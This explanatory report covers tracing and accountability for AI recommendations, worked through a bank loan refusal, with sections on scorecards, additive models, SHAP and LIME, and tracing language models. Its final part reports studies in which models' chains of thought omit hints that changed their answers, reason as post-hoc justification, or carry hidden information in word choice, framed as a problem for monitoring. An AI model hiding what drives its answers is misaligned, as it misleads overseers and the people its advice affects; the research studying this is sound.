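# Transparency and Traceability of AI Recommendations: Design, Cost, Adoption and Accountability

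## What does it mean to trace an AI recommendation?

Traceability is the ability to follow an artificial intelligence (AI) system's recommendation back to its inputs, the computation that produced it, and the data and design choices behind that computation. Banks, hospitals and benefits offices use such systems to advise staff. A staff member makes the decision, and that person or their employer may later have to defend it.

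Suppose a bank's system recommends declining a loan application. A loan officer reviews the file, agrees, and sends the refusal. The applicant asks why. The bank could send the figures that went into the system, or say that a short time in the current job counted most heavily. It could also explain that it built the system from ten years of its own lending, in which people who had just changed jobs repaid less often. These replies all seem to answer the question, but each traces something different.

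### Events, computation and origins

The events are what happened to this application: which figures went into the system, which version ran, what came out, and what the officer then did. The computation is how the system got from those figures to "decline". The origins are the past loans the bank used as training data, the outcome it chose to predict (such as default within one year or three), and the people who approved those choices.

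A bank can have any of these without the others. If it logs everything, it can run the same figures through the same version and get "decline" every time, yet still not know why. Suppose instead that the system is a short sum of points, like the credit scorecards lenders have long used, but the bank has since changed the points and nobody saved the application as it stood that day. The officer can explain how the present version works, but cannot show that this version, with these figures, turned down this applicant. Another bank might have detailed records of how it gathered its data and chose its target, which would help explain why its system tends to turn down people in new jobs. But if that system is a large neural network and nobody logged the case, the records cannot show whether the new job contributed to this refusal.

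Writers often use "traceability" for only part of this. The software engineering standard that *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes applies the word to relationships between items such as a requirement, a component and the test that checks it, which mostly concern origins. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, which covers both events and origins. Researchers who study the inside of language models mean the computation. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit tracing" for the search for internal units that cause an output. A vendor who calls a product traceable could mean any of these, so the bank should ask which.

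The events can also happen outside the system. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises an idea that Singh, Cobbe and Norval call decision provenance, which means following the data across all the connected components and organisations, not only through the model. If a credit bureau matched the applicant to a stranger's unpaid debt, an engineer could inspect the bank's model and find nothing wrong with it. Records can be missing inside organisations too. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described colleagues who copied AI-generated content into their work with no traceable source. If the loan officer had pasted the application into a public chatbot, the bank might have no record of the advice.

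### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency is the broadest of the related terms and means making information about a system available to someone outside it. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) compares how dozens of policy documents use these terms. It treats transparency as the starting point for the rest, with the operator releasing information without being asked. That information may still be of little use. The bank could publish its source code and the applicant would learn nothing from it. The paper cites earlier work that found such disclosure often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair.

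A model is interpretable, in the technical sense, if a person can understand how its inputs lead to its outputs. Linear models, where each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount, are the easiest to follow. Monotonic models, where increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction, are also fairly easy to follow, as are models with few inputs.

A person or a piece of software gives an explanation to a particular audience and selects what to include. The explanation may also come from a separate method that runs after the output is produced (a post-hoc explanation), in which case it can sound right and be wrong. A faithful explanation names what actually caused the output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an unfaithful one. Researchers at the AI company looked inside its Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and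 found two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A bank that asks a language model why it recommended "decline" could likewise get a fluent explanation that doesn't describe how the model produced that recommendation.

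The vocabulary is not settled. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is revising, says that transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". Williams and colleagues draw on technical authors who use "interpretability" for something built into a model and "explainability" for something added afterwards. So two banks could both promise interpretability, but one could mean that the officer will understand what a score means and the other that the officer can follow the whole calculation.

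Tracing a recommendation does not justify it. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adopts from earlier work the distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. "Your short time in the job counted most" is an explanation, but even the most complete trace of the computation does not settle whether a bank ought to hold a new job against someone.

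### Kroll's account of traceability

Williams and colleagues regard traceability as procedural, meaning the record-keeping that lets an organisation provide transparency and explanations on request. In *Outlining Traceability*, Kroll (2021) argues that it also requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Traceability in this sense connects records of how people built the system and what it did mechanically to the goals of governance, which are the purposes for supervising the system.

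In the loan case, the steps might go as follows. The log shows that the applicant had been in the job for four months. An analysis of the computation shows that this was the deciding factor. The design file shows that the developers included job length because it predicted default in the bank's past loans. The bank's own policy commits it to lending to young people who can repay, and young people change jobs more often. A reviewer who has all four can ask whether anyone checked how using job length affects young applicants, a question the reviewer could not have known to ask from the log alone.

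That standard is demanding because it covers events, computation and origins, and requires measuring them against a purpose. Kroll derived it from AI principles and policy documents from around the world. He turned these into requirements for software and found gaps between the requirements and the tools that practitioners had.

### Accountability needs a forum

Accountability is the term people use most loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had become a dustbin for good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

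Under this definition, a bank that publishes an annual statement about responsible AI has not given an account, because it chose what to say and nobody in particular could question it. The bank is also not accountable if a regulator can question it but nothing can happen to it as a result. Bovens notes that scholars disagree on this second point, and some think reporting and debate are enough. He sides with those who require the possibility of sanctions, but he prefers the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish and still gets people redress.

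By the same test, transparency alone is not accountability, since a bank could open all its files to the public and no one might read them. But a forum without information has nothing to judge, which is why NIST states that accountability presupposes transparency.

An organisation may owe accounts to many forums at once. Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that they want different information and judge by different standards. He calls the reverse difficulty the problem of many hands, where a forum facing a large organisation struggles to find out who contributed what. In the loan case, the contributors include the officer, the bank's managers, the company that built the system and the bureau that supplied the credit history. A good trace helps to show what each of them contributed.

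Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and later authors applied his definition to software. It fits reasonably well, but his actors are people and organisations. On this definition, the bank's system cannot be accountable for the refusal, however traceable it is, but the bank can be, and perhaps the officer too. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this institutional arrangement from accountability as a virtue, the sense in which people praise an official for being open and answerable. An organisation might have the virtue without a forum to answer to, or face a strict forum and have very little of the virtue.

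### Who asks, and what they need

The applicant is only one of the people who might want the trace.

| Who asks | Their question about the loan | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer (the user) | Should I follow this advice for this person? | The factors that mattered most, and the system's known weaknesses, before deciding |
| Applicant (the affected person) | Why was I refused, and is any of it wrong? | Plain reasons, the figures the bank used, and a way to challenge them |
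| Auditor | Does the system work as the bank claims, across all applicants? | Records of many cases, test results and version histories that the bank did not hand-pick |
| Developer | What caused this error, and how do we fix it? | The exact inputs and version, so as to rerun the case, plus access to the model and its training data |
| Court | On what grounds did the bank act, and who decided? | Records from the time of the decision, and assurance that nobody altered them since |

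A single document will rarely serve all five, since the developer's material would overwhelm the applicant and the applicant's two plain sentences would be useless for debugging. Whoever gives an explanation also chooses what to include, and may leave out the awkward parts. Williams and colleagues describe a proposal by Norval and others, "reviewability", which exposes the information people need to assess the system for themselves, as auditors in particular must.

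Brandes recounts the rule in US administrative law that judges review an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it thinks of later. The same concern applies to a private bank, even though it is not a federal agency. If the bank generates an explanation only after the complaint arrives, the explanation may describe the model correctly without showing what the officer relied on.

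Brandes proposes that a reader with only the decision record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see the limits of what it may be used for, re-derive it, and challenge it. Where human judgement makes it impossible to re-derive the decision, the record should state that and give the reason. The proposal is new, and Brandes tested it on invented records and 25 published statements by online platforms, none of them about loans. But its main observation, that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome and less often the step between them, does fit the loan. At the bank, that step is the moment when the officer agreed.

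An applicant with no realistic chance of a loan might still want reasons. Williams and colleagues explain that lawyers defend fair procedure on two grounds. The first is that it leads to better decisions, for instance by exposing a mistake. The second is that people deserve to know about the decisions others make for them, and to be heard, whether or not the result changes. On the second view, counting only the errors that a trace uncovers understates its value.

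### Why a trained model is hard to read

A programmer could write a rule for the bank that declines a loan if monthly debt repayments exceed half of monthly income. Whoever chose that rule can defend it. To train a model instead, developers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and run past loans through it. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual outcome and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* measures the error and *η* is a small step size. After many such steps the model may predict well, though nobody wrote a rule about debt. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, who work on tracing language models, compare the study of such systems to biology, because their mechanisms emerge without anyone intentionally programming them.

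Access to the weights does not fix this. A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the total. Take a neuron that computes max(0, 2*d* − *i*), where *d* is monthly repayments and *i* is monthly income. Its output is zero until repayments pass half of income, and then rises. This is easy to understand in isolation, but in a large network the output goes into thousands of other neurons along with the outputs of thousands of neighbours, and whether it pushes this application towards "decline" depends on all of them. A person with the weights can repeat the whole calculation exactly and still be unable to state the method. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* states that researchers understand the mathematics of the network exactly, but not why it results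 in the behaviour they see.

Individual neurons in language models may also be easier to understand than most researchers believed until recently. They had thought neurons were close to unreadable because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues as a working hypothesis that most neurons are now understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token, roughly each word, for its predictions to stay nearly the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family,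 the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the count rose about twentyfold. So a researcher may be able to label each neuron and still face far too many of them, acting together, to follow a single recommendation by eye.

### Design, cost and adoption

The bank and anyone else who must answer for such a system's advice face three questions. The first is whether engineers can design a system whose recommendations people can trace. They might build a model simple enough to read, or add records and tracing methods around a model that nobody can read.

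NIST warns that organisations may face a trade-off between predictive accuracy and interpretability. Researchers use the term "interpretability tax" for the accuracy, capability or computing power that a developer gives up to make a model traceable. Record-keeping and legal duties also cost money, and the bank would have to pay for them even if the interpretability tax were zero.

The claim that accountability must come before adoption can be a prediction or a demand. As a prediction, it means that officers, doctors and customers will refuse advice they cannot trace, which researchers can test by observing how people behave. Williams and colleagues seem closer to this reading when they suggest that accountability may reduce harm, and so raise trust and allow more effective use. As a demand, the claim means that an institution should not use a high-stakes system, one whose errors can seriously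 harm someone, until some forum can call it to account. Evidence about behaviour cannot settle whether that demand is right. If people happily adopted systems they cannot trace, the prediction would be wrong, but supporters of the demand would probably see more reason to insist on it.

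## Can a prediction model be readable without losing accuracy?

A prediction model can often be readable without losing accuracy when its data comes in tables, and where complex models are more accurate, the difference is usually small. Credit scores, sentencing risk scores and many hospital risk scores use such data, with a row for each person and columns whose meaning is plain, such as income or number of past arrests. A bank can therefore choose a readable model, one whose full calculation a person can follow, and its loan officer can see why the model recommended "decline" without a separate explanation method. Researchers have argued for 25 years about how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

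### Scorecards, trees and additive models

A scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant and compares the total with a cut-off. A hypothetical scorecard might have a maximum of 130 points and a cut-off of 90.

| Factor | Points available | This applicant | Points scored | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | Under 6 months: 5; 6 to 24 months: 15; longer: 30 | 4 months | 5 | 25 |
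| Debt repayments as a share of income | Over 50%: 0; 30% to 50%: 20; under 30%: 35 | 38% | 20 | 15 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | Two or more: 0; one: 15; none: 40 | None | 40 | 0 |
| Length of credit record | Under 2 years: 10; 2 to 5 years: 20; longer: 25 | 3 years | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 130 | | 85 | 45 |

The applicant is five points short, so the recommendation is "decline". Anyone can check the sum, and the last column shows that the new job and the debts account for most of the missing points. The officer can also work out that two more months in the same job would bring the total to 95, which passes.

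The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the log-odds of default as a weighted sum of the inputs, *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …. Analysts then scale the weights and round them to whole numbers, but rounding can make the model less accurate. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches among whole-number points directly. It minimises the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for every factor in the model, so a factor stays only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty. One result is a five-line scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Each line is worth one point or minus one, and the estimated risk rises from 11.9% at a score of −1 to 95.3% at a score of 4. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

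A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A rule list is simpler, because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. One list that Rudin presents predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Trees are readable only when they are small. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of branching points and end points.

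A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves. It has the form *g*(*y*) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, where each *f* is a curve that developers fit to the data and can plot, and *g* is a conversion, such as from probabilities to log-odds. A linear model has to give every extra year of age the same effect. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that with a curve, the estimated risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off.

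Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, so that a new job could count for more when debts are high. How much these terms help depends on the data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared several readable models on six datasets. For predicting bicycle rentals, a linear model had a typical error of 141.9. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular additive model, reduced this to 99.8, and adding pair terms reduced it to 49.4. On a diabetes dataset, the same three models scored 0.825, 0.829 and 0.831 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

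Koike says, though, that the fitted curves and pair surfaces are often too jagged for practitioners to check against what they know. The paper's alternative allows only smooth single peaks or dips, 15 of them in the main tests, and its error on the bicycle data was 66.0. Some additive models are therefore easier to read than others, and a bank that buys an "interpretable" one should ask to see the curves.

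### The reasons a lender must give

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must either send the principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the reasons must come from the factors the lender scored. The duty applies however complicated the lender's model is, and because it is in the statute, a regulator can't remove it by withdrawing guidance.

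A scorecard makes this duty easy to meet, although the bank still has to choose a benchmark for ranking the reasons. If it counts the points lost from the maximum, the new job comes first and the debts second. The commentary describes two other benchmarks, the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off and the average points of all applicants. Suppose applicants who just passed averaged 12 points for time in the job, 28 for debts, 33 for missed payments and 18 for credit record. This applicant falls 8 points short of them on debts and 7 on the job, so the order of the reasons switches. Both orders are correct, but an applicant following them would fix different things first.

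The law also requires less detail than the scorecard can provide. A lender may give "length of employment" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many lenders prefer models that nobody can read in this way. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, write that gradient boosting is the standard choice for highly accurate credit scoring. It adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Lenders often pair it with a post-hoc explanation, using a common method such as LIME or SHAP.

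LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one application and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. LIME presents the inputs with the largest weights in that sum as the explanation.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model estimates default risk from an applicant's time in the job and debts. Its average estimate is 10%, and its estimate for this applicant is 30%. If an analyst fills in only the applicant's short time in the job and lets the debts vary as they do among other applicants, the average estimate is 12%. If the analyst fills in only the applicant's debts, it is 18%. The short time in the job therefore adds 2 percentage points if it is filled in first and 12 if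 it is filled in after the debts, and SHAP assigns it the average, 7. The debts add 8 or 18, for an average of 13. The two shares sum to the 20-point gap between the applicant's estimate and the model's average.

On these figures, SHAP ranks the debts as the main reason, but LIME could still rank the job first. Suppose the estimated risk drops steeply between four and six months in a job but hardly changes as debts move between 35% and 45% of income. For applicants close to this one, only time in the job then makes much difference. SHAP compares the applicant with other applicants, while LIME measures how sensitive the output is to small changes, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. The results also depend on settings, such as which applicants SHAP uses for comparison and how much LIME's copies differ from the original, and lenders could exploit this to rig explanations.

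Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. This argument is stronger against LIME, which builds an approximate copy of the model, than against SHAP, whose shares add up exactly to the prediction. But SHAP's shares don't show how factors combine. In the example, half of the 20-point rise occurs only because the applicant has both a new job and high debts, which can't be seen from the shares of 7 and 13 points.

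Before the bank chooses a method, it could also find that two models with the same overall accuracy base their predictions on different inputs. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained 100 gradient-boosting models to identify what made a car act as it did in real driving scenes. All 100 performed within about 2% of one another. The researchers used SHAP to rank the inputs behind each prediction, and the rankings differed significantly between models. Rankings for neural networks trained on the same task differed too. The study was not about lending, but the differences arise because many good models can fit one dataset, which is common in credit data too.

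Readable models can also reach similar accuracy while describing the data differently. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, trained additive models of bicycle rentals in 92 configurations and found comparable accuracy but visibly different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) likewise reports that different algorithms for fitting additive models revealed different insights. A readable model guarantees that the reasons in the bank's letter are the ones that produced the refusal, but an equally good scorecard might have approved the same person.

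### The case against a trade-off

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests (models that combine the predictions of many decision trees), gave the classic statement of the trade-off between accuracy and readability in 2001. He wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods" and called this conflict the Occam dilemma. The idea became so familiar that the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated a 2016 funding call with a graph of accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the graph was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

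Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns have natural meanings. The best-known example involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use for bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. On records from Broward County in Florida, the rule list described above had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions using only age, prior offences and sex. Longer forms also leave more room for error: if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one mistake. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this comparison doesn't show that readable models can match the best machine learning. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did about as well as readable ones at predicting reoffending.

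Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. They improved accuracy far more by reading the models and correcting errors they noticed in the data. Benchmarks on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit because the data can't be corrected.

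Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The milder version seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equally accurate.

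### Why a simple model may exist

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Let *L*(*f*) be the error of a model *f*, and let *f** be the most accurate model available. The Rashomon set contains every model with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + *ε*, where *ε* is the extra error the user will tolerate.

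Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain why a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They treat models as points in a space, where models that make similar predictions are close together. For many families of models, every complex model has a simple one within some distance *δ*. If a small change in a model's predictions also causes only a small change in its error, a large Rashomon set should include whole regions of good models. Any region that extends at least *δ* from its centre will contain a simple model, with error at most *ε* above the best.

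In the paper's toy example, the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 526 simple models are enough for the accuracy guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the guarantee requires 5,156.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the simple models used in practice are not a random sample. No one can check the key condition either, because it concerns error across the whole population, not just on the data in hand. They therefore suggest an indirect sign. If several standard algorithms score about the same on a dataset, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort. If one complex method is well ahead of the rest, the theory gives little reason to expect a simple model to match it.

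In the 2025 paper, Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. Two applicants with identical files may behave differently, and no model of those files can tell them apart. This limits how accurate the best model can be and allows many others to be nearly as accurate. Loan default and reoffending are both noisy in this way.

A bank with millions of loans may care about a gain in accuracy that a researcher would consider negligible. It would then need a smaller *ε*, which leaves fewer acceptable models, and there may no longer be a readable one among them.

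### Evidence from lending and from benchmarks

The earliest direct evidence from lending came in Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman's 2001 paper. Hoadley designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. As Rudin recounts, he found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data, and that adding adjustments for overlapping groups of applicants did not improve performance. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that another Fair Isaac researcher had built on the same dataset.

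Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's result was an exception. The result also comes from one practitioner's account of his own employer's methods, and neural networks have improved greatly since. But a public contest that FICO ran in 2018 produced a similar result. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable and the black-box entries.

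Several reviews reach similar conclusions for other kinds of tabular data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, states that most algorithms predict about equally well from tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though whether the remaining difference matters depends on what the model is for.

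Recent benchmarks are less favourable to simple models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three readable models on seven datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best black box beat the best readable model by between 0.004 and 0.064 on six datasets and lost by 0.001 on the seventh. The gap was widest on a dataset where XGBoost, a gradient-boosting method, scored 0.942, the best readable model 0.878 and logistic regression only 0.476. Complex models therefore predict clearly better on some datasets, but a developer who tries only logistic regression could greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model.

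In the most thorough recent test on credit, Baesens and colleagues ran 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 scored highest, at 0.764. The best conventional method, a gradient-boosting model called CatBoost, scored 0.750. Out of 1,000 such pairs, TabPFN-3 would rank about 14 more correctly than CatBoost.

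TabPFN-3 is a foundation model for tables, meaning that its developers trained it in advance on a huge number of datasets, many of them artificial. The bank does not train the model further but gives it the new application along with past loans and their outcomes, and the model processes everything in one pass. The method is strongest when data is scarce. With 750 past loans, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, CatBoost 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, the advantage over CatBoost shrank to 0.009.

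TabPFN-3 also underestimated the overall default rate on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, whereas logistic regression was off by 0.08. Baesens and colleagues consider this minor for approving loans, which depends on ranking applicants by risk, but serious for managing a bank's total risk. A separate correction step can often fix the underestimate.

These results show that a complex model now beats logistic regression in credit scoring, by a margin that a large lender might well want. They don't show that it beats every readable model, since the 33 methods included no additive models, optimised scorecards or optimised trees. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. The Explainable Boosting Machine came out ahead, clearly when predicting quantities but only slightly when sorting cases into two classes. But they tested no black boxes, so their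 study can't show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses. A bank would learn more by testing an additive model and TabPFN-3 on its own past loans.

Not all researchers who build readable models agree that the trade-off is a myth. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write that people today often have to choose between readable models with limited performance and black boxes. Both views could be right, because Rudin mainly claims that accurate readable models exist, and the usual tools may still fail to find them.

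### Labour, raw data and hybrid models

Finding such a model takes computing time and human effort. Searching for the best short rule list is computationally hard, although specialised software solved the Florida case in under a minute. Billa and colleagues found that methods which insist on small models take significantly longer to train. The human effort may cost more than the computing. Somebody who knows lending has to decide which columns make sense and what a readable model would look like, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand. Selling a three-line rule also makes little money. Rudin argues that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

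Accurate models are harder to make readable when the data are images, text or raw signals. A single pixel or sound sample has no meaning of its own, so a short list of important pixels explains nothing. The labels also contain little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. In theory, this may leave far fewer models with nearly equal accuracy, and so less chance that one of them is readable. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate these fields.

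Some neural networks are partly readable. Rudin describes networks for recognising birds that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the actual computation. So far these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones their developers started from, though they are harder to train. A person can follow the final comparisons, but a neural network still computes what counts as similar. A bank faces this problem when it wants to use letters or free-text notes as well as figures, because that involves language models, and making those traceable has separate costs.

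Some developers combine both kinds of model in a hybrid, which applies readable rules where they work and sends the remaining cases to a black box. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid in which three rules about age and past crimes cover some defendants and a random forest handles the rest. Every rule applies only to defendants aged 24 or older, so all younger defendants get an opaque prediction.

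To measure this, Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculated the share of each demographic group that the rules covered and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. They used four methods to train thousands of hybrids on data about reoffending, income and employment. In several cases the rules covered almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another, a gap of close to 100 percentage points. Gaps were generally largest when the rules handled between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. With one method, African American defendants in the Florida data were generally less likely than other groups to get a readable prediction.

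Which component handled a person also depended partly on luck, since hybrids with nearly the same accuracy often sent the same person to different components. When the researchers capped the gap between groups at 5 percentage points during training, the gaps on new data shrank and accuracy barely changed, but individuals were still assigned arbitrarily.

A bank could easily build something similar by accident. Its rules might cover people with long employment and clean records, and leave the black box to handle anyone who started a job four months ago. That applicant has the same legal right to reasons as everyone else, but the bank would have to generate them with a method such as SHAP or LIME.

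## Can the recommendation of an existing language model be traced?

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with an ordinary language model, which can also read the applicant's letter and the officer's notes. The officer gives it the whole file, and it returns "decline" with a paragraph of reasons. Its developers did not design it to be traceable, but the bank could still look for the basis of the recommendation in those reasons, the model's internal computation, its training data or the documents it cites. Each provides some evidence, but none yet reliably explains why the model recommended refusing this applicant.

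| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can establish | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's own account | The loan file | Reasoning text and stated reasons | What the model wrote before and after its answer | The text may leave out what changed the answer |
| Tracing the computation | One prompt and the model's weights | A diagram of internal features and their effects | That a particular feature affected this output | It covers part of the computation and takes hours |
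| Influence functions | The output, the weights and the training data | A ranking of training examples | Roughly how the output would shift if an example counted for more or less | The estimates are approximate and very expensive |
| Text matching | The output and a searchable copy of the training data | Passages with the same wording | That the wording was in the training data | The passage may have had no effect |
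| Citing documents | The loan file and documents from a search | An answer with references | That a source supports a claim, once somebody checks | The model may have reached the answer without the source |

### The model's own account

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the steps people write down when solving a hard maths problem.

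In the loan case, the model might add up the repayments in six months of bank statements, write that they come to 38% of income, and use that figure in its next step. The written figure is then part of the computation, unlike a SHAP or LIME explanation, which separate software produces afterwards. The paragraph of reasons the officer reads is less direct evidence, because the model writes it last and may leave out parts of the chain of thought.

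A chain of thought can also leave out factors that changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another put the answer in the question's metadata, and another presented it as information obtained without authorisation. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

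Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions more frequent at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

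Both models are far out of date, and they could easily use the hints without writing anything about them. A calculation with many steps is more likely to leave some trace in the text. But many facts that should not affect a loan decision are as easy to use as those hints. A first name can suggest an applicant's age or ethnicity, and a model could respond to the name without mentioning it.

The bank could run a similar experiment by changing the time in the job from four months to four years throughout the file. It would need to test both versions several times, because a model's answers can vary between runs. If most of the "decline" answers became "approve", the time in the job affected the advice, whatever explanation came with it. This test works even if the vendor reveals nothing about the model, but it only covers the facts that somebody thinks to change.

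Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

- The model may already have settled on an answer, so that the reasoning is a justification for it. Researchers look for this with hint experiments.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing makes possible, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether the answers get worse as expected.
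- The exact choice of words may carry information that a reader can't see. Researchers reword the text while keeping its apparent meaning, and if performance drops, the original wording was doing hidden work.

No single test detects all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set. They note that Anthropic's recent evaluations still find unfaithful reasoning, though this is improving in its more powerful models. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, suggests that the model is less faithful in some scenarios than a previous-generation model.

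### How much reasoning is still visible

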